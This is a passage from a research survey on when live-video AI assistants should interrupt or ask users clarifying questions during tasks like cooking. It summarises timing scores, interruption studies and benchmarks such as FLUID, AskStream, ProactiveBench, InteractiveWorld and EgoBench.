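- **First sign** (81.20 seconds): the earliest frame with a specific hint that a remark may be needed. The start of a new step is not enough.
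- **Sufficient evidence** (82.84 seconds): the earliest frame that makes the need clear, here because the object is recognisably a fork.
- **Last useful moment** (85.38 seconds): the point at which the remark stops helping, because the user has finished the action, has begun to correct it, or has moved on in a way that assumes the remark. Here the cook was already reaching for the knife.

Language models drafted the annotations. Three of the researchers then reviewed all of the annotations for WTaG and about a tenth of those for HoloAssist. The models had marked the times when the evidence became sufficient, and the reviewers moved 79% of these times in WTaG, typically by about a second and a half.

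The anchors need some adapting for questions. Evidence is sufficient when it shows that a fact is missing and that the next step depends on it. In the coffee example, the first sign might be the kettle switching off while the user is still grinding beans. The evidence becomes sufficient when the user puts the grinder down and no thermometer is in view.

The last useful moment also comes earlier for a question than for an instruction, because the user has to answer and the assistant has to respond before the pour. Suppose the question takes two seconds, the answer three, and the advice to reheat two. FLUID's agent took a median of 1.15 seconds to start a correct reply in WTaG. With these delays, the assistant should start asking at least eight seconds before the pour.

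### A score for timing

Zhao and colleagues turn the anchors into a score between 0 and 1 for a remark that begins at time *t*:

$$s(t) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.7\left(\dfrac{t_{\text{evid}} - t}{t_{\text{evid}} - t_{\text{early}}}\right)^2 & t_{\text{early}} \le t < t_{\text{evid}} \\[2ex] \sqrt{\cos\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{t - t_{\text{evid}}}{t_{\text{latest}} - t_{\text{evid}}}\right)} & t_{\text{evid}} \le t < t_{\text{latest}} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

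The score is 0.3 at the first sign, rises to 1 when the evidence is sufficient, then falls, slowly at first and then quickly, to 0 at the last useful moment. The guide in the example began the correction at 83.35 seconds, which scores 0.98. The same words would have scored 0.82 at 82 seconds, when the object was not yet clearly a fork, and 0.48 at 85 seconds. A reply to the user scores highest at the end of the user's turn, and any earlier reply scores 0 because it would interrupt.

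To test the score, the researchers took 79 instructor remarks from WTaG and placed each at six moments, from too early to too late. Three raters judged how appropriate each placement was, from 0 to 10. The score's ranking of the six moments correlated with the raters' ranking at 0.83 on average, compared with 0.65 for a rule that only checks whether a remark falls inside the window.

The annotated windows matched the raters' judgments of which moments were acceptable better than a fixed window, which ran from six seconds before the guide's actual remark to three seconds after it. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the annotated windows scored 0.788 and the fixed one 0.713. Nearly all of that advantage came from replies, where the fixed window often included moments when the user was still speaking. For unprompted remarks, which include most clarifying questions, the two scored almost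 the same (0.781 and 0.773). The raters were co-authors of the paper and were watching recordings, so the study gives little evidence of how a cook would experience the same remarks.

### When human guides speak, and when they ask

A finished step is a natural place for a remark, but guides often said nothing there:

| After a completed step | WTaG (418 steps) | HoloAssist (649 steps) |
|---|---|---|
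| Necessary remark | 12.9% | 65.9% |
| Optional remark, such as "Nice" | 17.5% | 12.2% |
| No remark | 69.6% | 21.9% |

The students in WTaG had an outline of the recipe and could often carry on alone, while HoloAssist's performers depended on their instructors for each step. An assistant that spoke after every completed step would suit HoloAssist's performers much better than WTaG's students. The same probably applies to questions, since an interruption disrupts a user more when they are working independently.

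Zhao and colleagues chart how often guides used each category of speech, but they give no rate for questions in the text. They discuss only the main contrasts, which are that HoloAssist has more instructions and WTaG has more answers, approvals and corrections. Under their rules, a question prompted by an unclear state of the scene is necessary, as are most requests for a better view.

FLUID's annotations leave out remarks that rely on knowledge unavailable from the camera view, the dialogue or the task instructions. For example, if a guide knew that the kettle had a faulty switch and told the user to boil the water again, FLUID would exclude that remark. This is fair to an assistant that could not have known about the switch. But that assistant might still need to ask about the water, and the benchmark would not count its silence as a missed question.

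### How well assistants find the moment

The FLUID agent is built around one open VLM, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It combines the model's visual observations with the dialogue in a shared record of the task. The agent can speak unprompted in four cases: when the user makes a mistake that matters, starts an action with a critical amount or method, completes a step, or gets stuck. It drops a planned remark if the evidence for it disappears or the remark is no longer timely. Missing information is not one of the four cases, so the agent has no dedicated way to start a clarifying question.

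Zhao and colleagues compared it with four other live video systems. The table gives each system's average timing score over all the remarks it needed to make unprompted, counting a missing or wrong remark as 0.

| System | WTaG | HoloAssist |
|---|---|---|
| FLUID agent | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| ProAssist | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| JoyAI-VL-Interaction | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| VideoLLM-online | 0.015 | 0.018 |
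| Human guides | 0.921 | 0.881 |

The human scores are high partly because the annotations describe those same guides' remarks. Even so, every system missed or mistimed nearly all of the guidance users needed. The FLUID agent was better than Gemini at replying to users in WTaG, scoring 0.209 against 0.126, but fewer than 17% of all its remarks were appropriate, compared with more than 83% of the guides'. Systems did particularly badly on questions asking the user for missing information.

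A further experiment on WTaG tested when to speak separately from what to say. The researchers made Gemini respond once at every moment when a remark was necessary and kept it silent otherwise. Its score for unprompted remarks rose from 0.063 to 0.259. Also giving it the type of evidence, such as an error or a finished step, added little (0.273), but adding a specific observation raised the score to 0.354. JoyAI improved from 0.023 to 0.127 when given the timing, and to 0.178 with the observations. Timing was therefore a large part of the problem, though Gemini still failed to give most of the right guidance even with both the timing and the observations.

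### Waiting for evidence instead of the clock

An assistant can score well on timing without looking at the video. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, tested a rule that warns of a mistake 25 seconds into every step and declares the step complete at 30 seconds. On Ego-MC-Bench, a cooking benchmark with live corrections from a human coach, the rule achieved an F1 score of 0.373 for detecting mistakes, compared with 0.27 for the best published model. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed mistakes, and a perfect score is 1. The benchmark accepts any warning within 15 seconds of the annotated mistake, so it often accepts a well-timed guess.

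The timer would be useless as an assistant, since it confirmed none of the steps in time. Chen therefore looked for the best combinations of mistake detection and step confirmation that any policy could achieve without the video. Such policies could match all 18 published results that Chen compared on Ego-MC-Bench. They could also match the results of twelve models that Chen ran, without extra training, on QICD, a second cooking benchmark.

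Many of the models' errors came from speaking too soon. Every five seconds, the benchmark prompts a model to judge whether the step is complete and, if not, whether something has gone wrong. The small open model Qwen3-VL-2B raised a false alarm in 56% of the QICD steps that people did correctly. In 83% of the steps with a false alarm, the first one came at the first check. Models also ask questions too early in the AskStream benchmark, as discussed in the next section.

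Chen's remedy was to train the model on pairs of moments from the same recording at the same elapsed time. In one kind of pair, a step has just ended at the first moment, while at the other a different step still has at least 20 seconds to run. The kitchen, the cook and the elapsed time are the same in both, so the model has to find the difference elsewhere. Chen trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 209 videos from QICD:

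| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a finished step from an unfinished one at equal elapsed time | 66% | 90–92% |
| Tells a mistake from correct work at equal elapsed time | 59% | 75–77% |
| Correct steps confirmed in time, QICD | 10.5% | 40.8% |
| Correct steps confirmed in time, Ego-MC-Bench | 14.4% | 59.0% |

A policy that used only the elapsed time would get 50% on the first two measures. If it also used how long each instruction usually takes, it would get 65% for finished steps and 54% for mistakes. When Chen replaced the QICD videos with other recordings, usually of the same recipe, one trained model's rate of timely confirmation fell from 41.2% to 13.4%, mostly because it confirmed steps late or never. The model produced no messages when the videos were replaced with black frames.

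The training improved the model's timing more than its understanding of mistakes. The model still missed most mistakes in Ego-MC-Bench. In a manual check of 25 detections, it named the annotated mistake in full in only 9 and named a different mistake in 13. An assistant with that weakness could interrupt at a good moment but ask about the wrong thing.

Chen did not test questions, and waiting for evidence doesn't always work for them because the evidence may never appear. A plain kettle doesn't show the water's temperature, so an assistant trained only to wait for that information would stay silent while the user poured. The assistant also needs a clock to estimate how long the water has been cooling and to ask before it is too late for the answer to help.

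### Waiting for a break between sub-tasks

Once the assistant has a reason to ask, waiting a few seconds can make the question less disruptive. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short computer tasks. Half also saw a news item or a stock-trading decision about halfway through a task, and the other half saw the same material between tasks. The table compares speed on interrupted and uninterrupted tasks, and annoyance in the two groups.

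| Main task | Slowdown when interrupted midway | Extra annoyance compared with an interruption between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 24% | 68% |
| Counting words | 27% | 106% |
| Reading a passage | 7% | 31% |
| Reading a tournament chart | 10% | 41% |
| Selecting words | 16% | 50% |
| Filling in a form | 3% | 40% |

People interrupted between tasks did not slow down significantly. Those interrupted midway through a task made about two errors per ten tasks, compared with one in the other group, and their anxiety rose by 11.7 points instead of 6.3 on a scale from 20 to 80. They also made extra errors in tasks that were not interrupted, perhaps because they were keeping some attention free for the next interruption.

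The interruptions disrupted counting most, so an assistant should avoid asking questions while a cook is counting scoops. The effects may not be the same size in a kitchen, though, because the interruptions lasted roughly 20 seconds, hid the work on the screen and were unrelated to it, whereas a question about the water takes a few seconds and concerns the coffee.

Later experiments looked at breaks within a task. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) found that people resumed sooner and were less annoyed when interruptions came at the breaks with the lowest mental workload. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2025), 48 students learned a sequence of six quick sub-tasks, arranged in two groups of three. An interruption before the third sub-task, inside the first group, harmed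 the next response more than one before the second or fourth. This held whether or not the third sub-task repeated the first.

Hirsch and colleagues had expected the break between the two groups, before the fourth sub-task, to be the best moment, but their results did not show that it was better than the others. They also describe an earlier experiment in which interrupting people at well-chosen breaks reduced annoyance and frustration but did not help them resume any faster. Adamczyk and Bailey also measured users' emotional state and opinion of the system, along with their performance, in *If Not Now, When?* For a kitchen assistant, annoyance may matter more than a brief delay, because an irritated user may switch it off.

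A field study of programming supports the same conclusion. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days while an assistant made 229 unprompted suggestions. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at natural breaks, such as just after saving a finished set of changes to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, such as after declining an edit by the AI. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from those of mood and content, since someone who has just rejected a suggestion may not want another.

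A message needs useful content even when it comes at a break in the task. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers engaged with 53.3% of 398 unprompted interventions, ignored or missed 34.7% and found 12.1% disruptive. Interventions were most effective overall at breaks between sub-tasks. But many of the assistant's messages only acknowledged completed code and asked whether the user needed more help, and users ignored about half of these. Users would probably respond the same way to a kitchen assistant that asked "Need anything else?" after each step.

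These findings suggest that once the assistant has sufficient evidence that it needs to ask, it should wait for the next break, provided that the break comes before the last useful moment. Waiting does little harm, because FLUID's score is still 0.84 halfway between the moment the evidence becomes sufficient and the last useful moment. If no break is coming, the assistant should interrupt only when the answer is worth the greater disruption, such as when the user is about to serve undercooked chicken.

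### Open questions, checks and readings

The wording determines how much work the user has to do and what the assistant can learn from the reply.

| Wording | Example | Best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "How many scoops went in?" | Different answers lead to different advice | The user has to remember and put the answer into words |
| Yes-or-no check | "Four scoops?" | One answer is much likelier than the rest | The user says yes without checking |
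| Request for a reading | "What does the thermometer read?" | The number matters and an instrument is at hand | Fetching and reading the instrument takes time |
| Request to move the camera | "Could you look down at the scale?" | The fact is visible from another angle | The user moves and the view is no better |
| Conditional instruction | "If the filter is in, grind the beans." | The user can easily check the condition | The assistant gets no direct answer |

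Zhao and colleagues do not measure whether open or yes-or-no questions get better answers. The choice depends on how many possibilities are left. Suppose a recipe calls for four scoops of coffee and the assistant thinks one, two, three or four are equally likely. An open question would take one turn, while yes-or-no questions would take two, even if the assistant began with "More than two?". If the assistant saw most of the scoops and is 90% sure there were four, "Four scoops?" will usually be enough, and the user can answer with a nod.

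A yes-or-no question can also be enough when only two pieces of advice are possible. To choose between "pour" and "reheat", the assistant only needs to know whether the water is hot enough, not its exact temperature.

The risk of a careless yes depends on what the yes would lead to. Return to the chicken from the previous section, where serving it undercooked is a loss of 100 and cooking it needlessly long is a loss of 5. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is undercooked, and that one user in five says yes without looking at the thermometer:

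- "Is it at 165 °F?" leads to undercooked chicken with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, an expected loss of 4. That is no better than advising more cooking without asking.
- "Is it still below 165 °F?" leads to needless cooking with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, an expected loss of 0.8.

Asking "What does the thermometer read?" is safer still, because the user can't answer it with just "yes". If the thermometer has a dial, the user should read the number aloud, since VLMs often misread dials. Showing a digital display to the camera may be easier, and it also lets the assistant check the display again later.

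A conditional instruction, such as "If the filter is in, grind the beans", lets the user decide and needs no reply. PrISM, an assistant discussed in a later section, is one source of such instructions. If the user then starts grinding, the assistant can infer that the filter is probably in place and should update its belief state, the running set of probabilities it keeps about the user's step and the scene. This is weaker evidence than an answer, because the user may have heard only "grind the beans". A conditional instruction also fails if the user can't check the condition. For example, someone without a thermometer can't follow "If the water is above 195 °F, pour".

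All of these remarks should be short, especially for experienced users. In a 20-person study of *Pro²Assist* (2026), a task assistant for augmented-reality glasses, some participants accepted the timing and content of its messages but wanted them shorter. Most of those participants had done the task before.

### Asking for a better view

A request to move the camera works best when it names the movement. "I can't see the scale" leaves the user to guess what to do, while "Look down a little" does not. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Clarifier*, which appeared at the AAAI conference, describe an add-on for existing VLMs that produces such requests. It works in four steps:

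1. A VLM picks out the object that the user's request is about, such as a menu.
2. An object detector looks for it in the picture. If the detector finds nothing, the system asks the user to point the camera at the object.
3. The system checks whether the object is too small, too large or cut off at the edge, and measures how blurred it is.
4. It gives a matching instruction, such as "Move further away" or "Hold steady", and repeats the checks until the picture is clear.

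Ordinary image-processing code judges direction and sharpness, so the VLM doesn't have to. Yang and colleagues tested the add-on with 500 flawed pictures from smart glasses, each labelled with the right correction. The strict score requires the exact correction, while the loose score also gives credit for a partly correct one, such as "left" when the answer is "top left".

| Model | Strict score, alone | Strict score, with the add-on | Loose score, alone | Loose score, with the add-on |
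|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.2% | 64.6% | 60.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 61.4% | 57.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.4% | 47.4% | 53.2% | 70.0% |

The strict score rose by 12 to 21 points for all eight models that Yang and colleagues tested, and by almost 16 on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may need less help. Even the best combination gave an inexact correction for more than a third of the pictures. In a kitchen, the model might ask the user to look left when the scale is below the frame, and then have to ask again.

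The test compared the system's instructions with labels on still pictures, so it doesn't show how often users ended up with a better view. The add-on also depends on a request in which the user names or points at the object. A task-guidance assistant would have to identify the object from the recipe instead, for example by looking for the scale when the next step is to weigh the coffee.

### A coffee question, rewritten

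Suppose the user is tilting a plain kettle over the grounds when the assistant says, "I'm not completely sure about the water. Is everything okay with it?"

The question comes too late, because the water will reach the grounds before the user can answer. It also doesn't mention temperature, so the user may think the assistant means the amount of water. And the easiest reply is "yes", which would spoil the cup if the water is too cool.

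A better question is "Did the kettle switch off more than five minutes ago?", asked when the user has finished grinding and puts the grinder down. The right number of minutes depends on the kettle, but the user can probably answer without measuring anything. The assistant tells the user to pour if the answer is no and to reheat the water if it is yes, so a careless yes wastes a minute or two rather than a cup of coffee. If the user doesn't remember, the assistant gives the advice it would have given without asking.

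If fewer than eight seconds remain before the pour, there isn't time for a question and a reply. The assistant can give a conditional instruction instead: "If the kettle's been off for five minutes, reheat it first."

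## Do current models ask when they should?

Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that most models seldom ask for information they need and the better ones often ask too early. AskStream and ProactiveBench score a model's questions and requests directly, while InteractiveWorld and EgoBench score whole tasks in which a question can help. All four provide better evidence about missed questions than about needless ones.

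### How AskStream works

Earlier video benchmarks let a model either wait or answer, on the assumption that the evidence would appear if the model watched long enough. *AskStream* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) added asking the user as a third choice. The benchmark, released in October, contains 438 videos and 1,401 questions from users. The videos average 11 minutes, and the longest runs almost two hours.

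The model watches each video as it plays. While a user's question is open, the model decides once a second whether to wait, ask or answer. It can ask once and answer once. If it asks for the right information at the right time, it receives it and can then answer. If it asks for the wrong information or at the wrong time, it fails and moves on to the user's next question.

The benchmark has eight subtasks, each with a different kind of missing information. The table gives an example of each subtask. It also shows how Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model tested, scored when it picked its question from a list and when it had to write one.

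| What is missing | Example | Score, from a list | Score, in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear view of an object | "How many tea bags are on the table?", with the tea bags blurred | 37.17% | 27.61% |
| The right viewpoint | "Which drawer did the person put the key into?", with the person's body in the way | 17.46% | 29.40% |
| Who or what a private name refers to | "What did Noni give Buddy?" | 33.26% | 35.79% |
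| The meaning of an invented action | Which figure performed a movement with a made-up name? | 17.73% | 0% |
| The user's meaning | "Let me know when that person picks up the cup", with two people in view | 31.13% | 35.87% |
| A correct premise | The user mentions a red jacket, but the jacket is blue | 43.10% | 32.12% |
| The user's preference | "Which of these three chairs would suit me best?" | 64.03% | 14.41% |
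| An up-to-date preference | The user used to prefer black lamps, but all three lamps are black | 81.36% | 18.43% |

The scores for preferences fell from 64% and 81% when the model chose a question from a list to below 20% when it had to write its own. The list included the right question, so it showed the model which feature of the chairs or lamps might matter. An assistant in a kitchen has no such list, so the scores in the last column are a better guide to how it would do.

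The right time to ask depends on the subtask. If the user wants to know which chair would suit them, the model can ask about their taste immediately and then wait for the chairs to appear. If an object is blurred, the model has to keep watching until the object comes into view, and asking earlier counts as a failure.

### The Ask-F1 score

Ask-F1 combines a score for asking with a score for answering. Annotators marked the period in which each action would be appropriate. An action at time *t*, in a window that runs from *s* to *e*, earns

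$$T(t) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{t - s}{e - s} & s \le t < e \\[1.5ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The credit is highest at the start of the window and falls steadily to 0 at the end. The asking score, $S_{\text{ask}}$, is the average credit over all the users' questions, with 0 for a question from the model that requests the wrong thing. The answering score, $S_{\text{ans}}$, is the average credit for correct answers, counted only where the model had already asked successfully. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

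$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2\, S_{\text{ask}}\, S_{\text{ans}}}{S_{\text{ask}} + S_{\text{ans}}}$$

Suppose an assistant handles ten users' questions. In six cases it asks for the right thing a quarter of the way through the window, which earns 0.75 each time, so its asking score is 4.5 / 10 = 0.45. It then answers five of those six correctly, halfway through the window, which earns 0.5 each time, so its answering score is 2.5 / 6, or about 0.42. Its Ask-F1 is 0.43, which is not its success rate, since it handled half of the ten cases correctly from start to finish.

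Ask-F1 also penalises an assistant for waiting until the user reaches a break. The windows for asking add up to 30.47 hours, so they last at least 78 seconds on average, and an assistant that waited 20 of those seconds to ask would lose about a quarter of the credit. It would lose far less credit for the same delay under FLUID's timing score. When Wang and colleagues tried two other curves for the credit, Gemini's overall score ranged from 42.34% to 56.11%, but the ranking of the seven general models stayed the same.

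### Scores on AskStream

The table shows the overall results for those seven models and for AURA, the best of seven models built to watch live video and speak unprompted.

| Model | Asking, from a list | Answering, from a list | Ask-F1, from a list | Ask-F1, in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 44.63% | 62.80% | 52.18% | 29.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.87% | 24.37% | 22.48% | 12.99% |
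| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.11% | 23.62% | 20.50% | 14.69% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.64% | 20.87% | 19.69% | 12.92% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 31.75% | 12.17% | 17.60% | 14.07% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 19.35% | 14.41% | 16.52% | 9.10% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 10.48% | 24.38% | 14.66% | 7.99% |
| AURA | 10.85% | 5.41% | 7.22% | 4.01% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash also judged the answers in the last column, including its own, so those scores could be biased in its favour. People checked 300 of its judgements and agreed with them about as often for Gemini's output (93.75%) as for other models' output (93.27%), so there is no clear sign of bias.

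The live-video models did worst, and two of them scored 0 on everything. Their designers built them to decide when to speak, not to ask for missing information. They are also small. Six of the seven build on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of design and size.

The general models' main error was asking too early, which fits Chen's finding that models report mistakes too soon. The result also reflects the test's rules, since one early question ends the attempt. In a kitchen, asking a little early how many scoops went into the filter may only distract the user for a moment.

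### The value of asking, and the difficulty of timing it

A separate test by Wang and colleagues indicates how much a good question can help a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B. They took 130 events from 78 videos, blurred the object that mattered and offered the model five possible answers. It chose correctly 42.3% of the time. After the request for a clear view of the object, its accuracy rose to 62.3%, almost the same as with the original video (63.1%). A clear view of an irrelevant object helped little, so the gain came from the relevant evidence rather than the extra video.

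The test seems to have revealed the object on a fixed schedule, so it measures how much the evidence helps, not the model's ability to ask for it. Asking would not fix every error, because the model still got more than a third of the answers wrong when everything was in view.

To find out what holds models back, the researchers gave Gemini 3.8 Flash some of the decisions in advance. On the subtask with blurred objects, its Ask-F1 was 37.17% without help. Telling it when to ask raised the score to 58.30%, more than any other single piece of help. Telling it both when and what to ask raised the score to 81.00%. This was one model on one subtask, but FLUID reports a similar result from telling another Gemini model when to speak.

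On the same subtask, Gemini scored 27.61% when it could ask only one question, phrased in its own words. As the limit rose from 1 to 16 questions, its score climbed and then levelled off at about 52%. When Gemini could ask more than once, a bad question used up part of the allowance but did not end the attempt, so the extra questions served as second chances. Ask-F1 does not penalize these extra questions, but a user who had just heard several misplaced ones would probably not think the assistant had improved.

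The main test kept the model's memory of the video but cleared the dialogue after each of the user's questions. Keeping the dialogue too added 4.40 points on ambiguous requests and 5.38 on unknown preferences, because a user's taste often carries over to the next question. It made little difference when the doubt was visual, because a blurred object has to be resolved from the current video.

Memory of the video itself mattered much more. The general models kept the last ten seconds as images and older footage as progressively shorter summaries. When Gemini had only the last ten seconds, its overall score fell from 52.18% to 41.70%. An assistant with this limit, helping someone make coffee, would be unable to recall when the kettle boiled if that was more than ten seconds ago.

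### ProactiveBench: asking for a better picture

In *ProactiveBench* (March 2026), De Min, Roy and colleagues tested whether 22 models would ask a person to improve a picture that was too poor to answer from. They adapted seven existing datasets, so that the person could:

- move a block that hides an object;
- wait for an obstruction in a video to pass, or rewind;
- turn an object to show a more useful side;
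- remove blur, noise or other damage from a photograph;
- add strokes to an unfinished sketch;
- go to another moment in an instructional video;
- move the camera to show more of an object.

In the main test, the model chose from a list of one or more requests, four possible answers and "I don't know". After a suitable request, it saw the next picture in the sequence, which was usually clearer. A wrong answer or "I don't know" ended the attempt.

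The models were right 79.8% of the time when they received the clear picture straight away, but only 17.5% of the time on average when they had to get it through their own requests. The gap was widest for objects hidden behind blocks, where accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%.

A model has to be persistent to pass the hidden-object test, because the block moves in small steps and the object becomes fully visible only after seven moves in the same direction. A model that chose to continue 90% of the time at each step would make all seven moves in only 48% of attempts (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A real user would simply pick up the block. But the need for persistence explains only part of the failure, since more than half of the models made almost no requests in this test.

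Larger models were not consistently better. InternVL3-1B reached the right answer 27.1% of the time and InternVL3-8B only 12.7%. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 34.0%. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, scored 24.8%, but its average was only 13.3% without the scenario that used cropped photographs and let the person move the camera. In that scenario, GPT-5.2 recognised 93.6% of the objects and made almost no requests.

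De Min and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models had seen these photographs in training, but could not check. Either way, in nearly all of these cases GPT-5.2 had no need to ask for a better view. Whether a model should ask depends on what that model can recognise, so a fixed set of items can't determine this for every model.

The researchers also let 17 open models respond in their own words to a smaller set of pictures. The best, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B, made a valid request in 10.7% of cases. Most valid requests were for better image quality or more detail in a sketch. The models almost never asked for an object to be turned around, although a cook can easily turn a packet so that its label faces the camera.

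### Asking instead of admitting ignorance

A model may choose a request because it detects what is missing, or because it avoids answering "I don't know". To tell these apart, De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with useless ones from other scenarios. For example, a model shown an unfinished sketch might be offered the option to rewind the video. A model that had detected what was missing should choose requests less often after this change.

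Three of the six highlighted models chose requests less often: LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B by 60%, LLaVA-OV-7B by 86% and InternVL3-8B by 90%. These three had seldom asked before. The three that had asked more continued to choose requests, and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B's rate rose from 37% to 49%. Its requests mostly reflected a tendency to avoid abstaining.

The result is a reason not to judge an assistant by how many questions it asks. A developer could run the same check on a kitchen task by offering the model the option "Ask the user to look at the scale" when the missing fact is the water temperature. A model that picks this option has not understood what information is missing.

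### Why hints led to runaway requests

The researchers then added a hint to each prompt, such as a reminder that moving the block might reveal what was behind it. The models made an average of 1.9 more requests per item, and their average accuracy rose from 17.5% to 25.8%, which was no better than choosing at random. In 16.0% of cases, the models kept making requests until they reached the step limit, without naming the object.

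One likely cause is that the hint appeared at every step, while the model had no record of its earlier requests. But in a separate test without hints, showing models their previous steps raised the average number of requests from 0.5 to 1.8 and lowered accuracy by 7 points, and 12.9% of attempts ran to the limit. The earlier requests seem to have served as examples to copy. In both tests, models relied too much on what the prompt suggested and too little on whether the current picture was already clear enough.

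Individual models differ widely from the average. With hints, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B increased its requests from 0.7 to 8.4 per item and gained 9 points in accuracy. o4-mini made 1.3 requests per item and improved from 34.0% to 55.7%. A stronger model may make good use of an instruction to ask, but a developer should check what the assistant does once it has the answer. De Min and colleagues also trained two models to make better requests, which the next section covers.

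### InteractiveWorld: when the user can move

The video in AskStream is recorded, so the assistant's words can change it only in ways the researchers prepared. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated world, where the assistant's advice can change much more. One model acts as the assistant and sees what a simulated person sees. A second model controls that person and carries out the advice. After each action, the assistant can interrupt, stay silent or declare the task finished.

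The benchmark built on this world has 120 tasks, such as cooking for guests with allergies or finding a tool in a cabinet. The simulated person completed all of them with perfect guidance and none without guidance. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of 12 models at guiding the person, who completed 41.7% of the tasks with its help, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 33.3%. In 70% to 86% of failed tasks, depending on the model, the first error was in perception or memory, and a well-chosen question might have prevented that kind of error.

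The models that Wang and colleagues studied asked for information without being instructed to. They asked the user to look or walk around, to turn over a package to show its label, and to say where objects were in relation to the user. The models tested in ProactiveBench rarely made such requests. Wang and colleagues do not report how often their models asked or whether asking helped, so their study shows only that some recent models can ask without being given a list of options.

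The benchmark scores models on "proactivity", with results ranging from 21.9% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 53.4% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 44.4% despite completing the most tasks. The published scores do not separate questions from warnings and other unprompted help, so it isn't clear which of these models is best at asking questions.

Needless requests have little effect on success in this simulation. One group of tasks is meant to test whether the assistant can warn of mistakes without interrupting unnecessarily, but success depends on the final state of the objects. The simulated person is also told to follow the assistant's guidance, so they won't switch it off in annoyance. A separate measure of wasted effort gives a hint of how much extra work needless requests cause. When guiding a person who couldn't see, Claude Fable 5.1 led them through 6.75 times as many actions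 as perfect guidance would have needed. Some of the extra actions may have been useful searches for information, but the measure doesn't separate these from wasted ones.

### EgoBench: a user who leaves things out

*EgoBench* (2026), by Liu, Niu and colleagues, has 1,590 tasks set in kitchens, restaurants, shops, warehouses and homes. An assistant watches a first-person clip of 10 to 30 seconds and uses software tools to carry out the user's request, for instance by looking up a wine's origin and adding a cheaper one to a shopping cart. The request often leaves out information. In some tasks, the simulated user holds back an important detail at first, so the assistant has to ask for it.

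Each of the eight models faced three kinds of user:

| User | Gemini 3.1 Pro, tasks completed | Qwen3.6-Plus, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, over several turns | 36.21% | 24.84% |
| Impatient or distracting, over several turns | 27.03% | 17.23% |
| Gives all the details at once | 41.60% | 8.30% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, 34.95%. Most models did worse with the impatient user, who might add irrelevant details or end the conversation if a reply was too long.

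Qwen3.6-Plus did much better with the cooperative user than with one who gave every detail at once. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the user's help with planning rather than to the benefit of asking. The cooperative user presented one requirement at a time and corrected the assistant's mistakes. More conversation did not necessarily help either. Two of the weakest models used at least as many turns as the best ones.

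EgoBench counts a question as a failure when the user has given all the details at once, which makes it the only one of the four benchmarks with a clear penalty for over-asking. But its error analysis groups these questions with badly formatted tool calls, so the published figures don't show how often models over-asked.

### What the benchmarks miss about needless questions

A fair test needs moments when the assistant should ask and moments when it should not. Suppose an assistant could ask a question at 100 moments in a cooking session, and asking is worthwhile at ten of them. An assistant that asks every time interrupts the user needlessly 90 times, but it can still get a perfect score on a benchmark that includes only the ten worthwhile moments.

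Every user question in AskStream requires the model to ask something first, and the model's instructions state this. A model can lose marks for asking at the wrong time or for the wrong thing, but AskStream doesn't test whether it can recognize when to answer without asking.

ProactiveBench has a milder form of the same problem. De Min and colleagues removed every item that at least six of the 22 models answered correctly from the first picture, cutting the benchmark from 17,909 items to 7,557. This filter stops models from scoring well by guessing from the first picture, but it also removes most of the cases where an immediate answer was right.

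They also published results without the filter, which allow a rough estimate of over-asking. On damaged photographs, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made an average of 0.9 requests over all 4,856 images and 2.0 over the 1,095 that remained after filtering. On the 3,761 easier images, it must therefore have averaged about

$$\frac{0.9 \times 4856 - 2.0 \times 1095}{3761} \approx 0.6$$

The model asked much less when the images were easier, as it should, but it still asked about them fairly often. Some of those requests may have been useful, because an image counted as easy even if most of the models failed on it.

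Both benchmarks already contain the material for a better test. AskStream's blurred clips have clear originals, and ProactiveBench's sequences end in a clear picture. Researchers could mix clear and unclear versions of the same item, stop telling the model that it must ask a question, and count how often it asks one for each version. This would measure how often the model asks needlessly as well as how often it fails to ask when it should.

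Even then, two differences from task guidance would remain. The first is that the missing information is often easy to notice, as in some tests of abstention. Unlike a plain kettle, a blurred patch is a clue that something is missing, and AskStream's instructions also state that some objects are hidden.

The second is the kind of information requested. In the AskStream subtasks closest to perception uncertainty, and throughout ProactiveBench, the model asks for a better picture. AskStream's other subtasks concern names, definitions, premises and preferences. None of them requires the model to ask the user for a fact about the scene that no view would show, such as when the kettle boiled. FLUID includes some questions of this type.

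### Models missing from the comparisons

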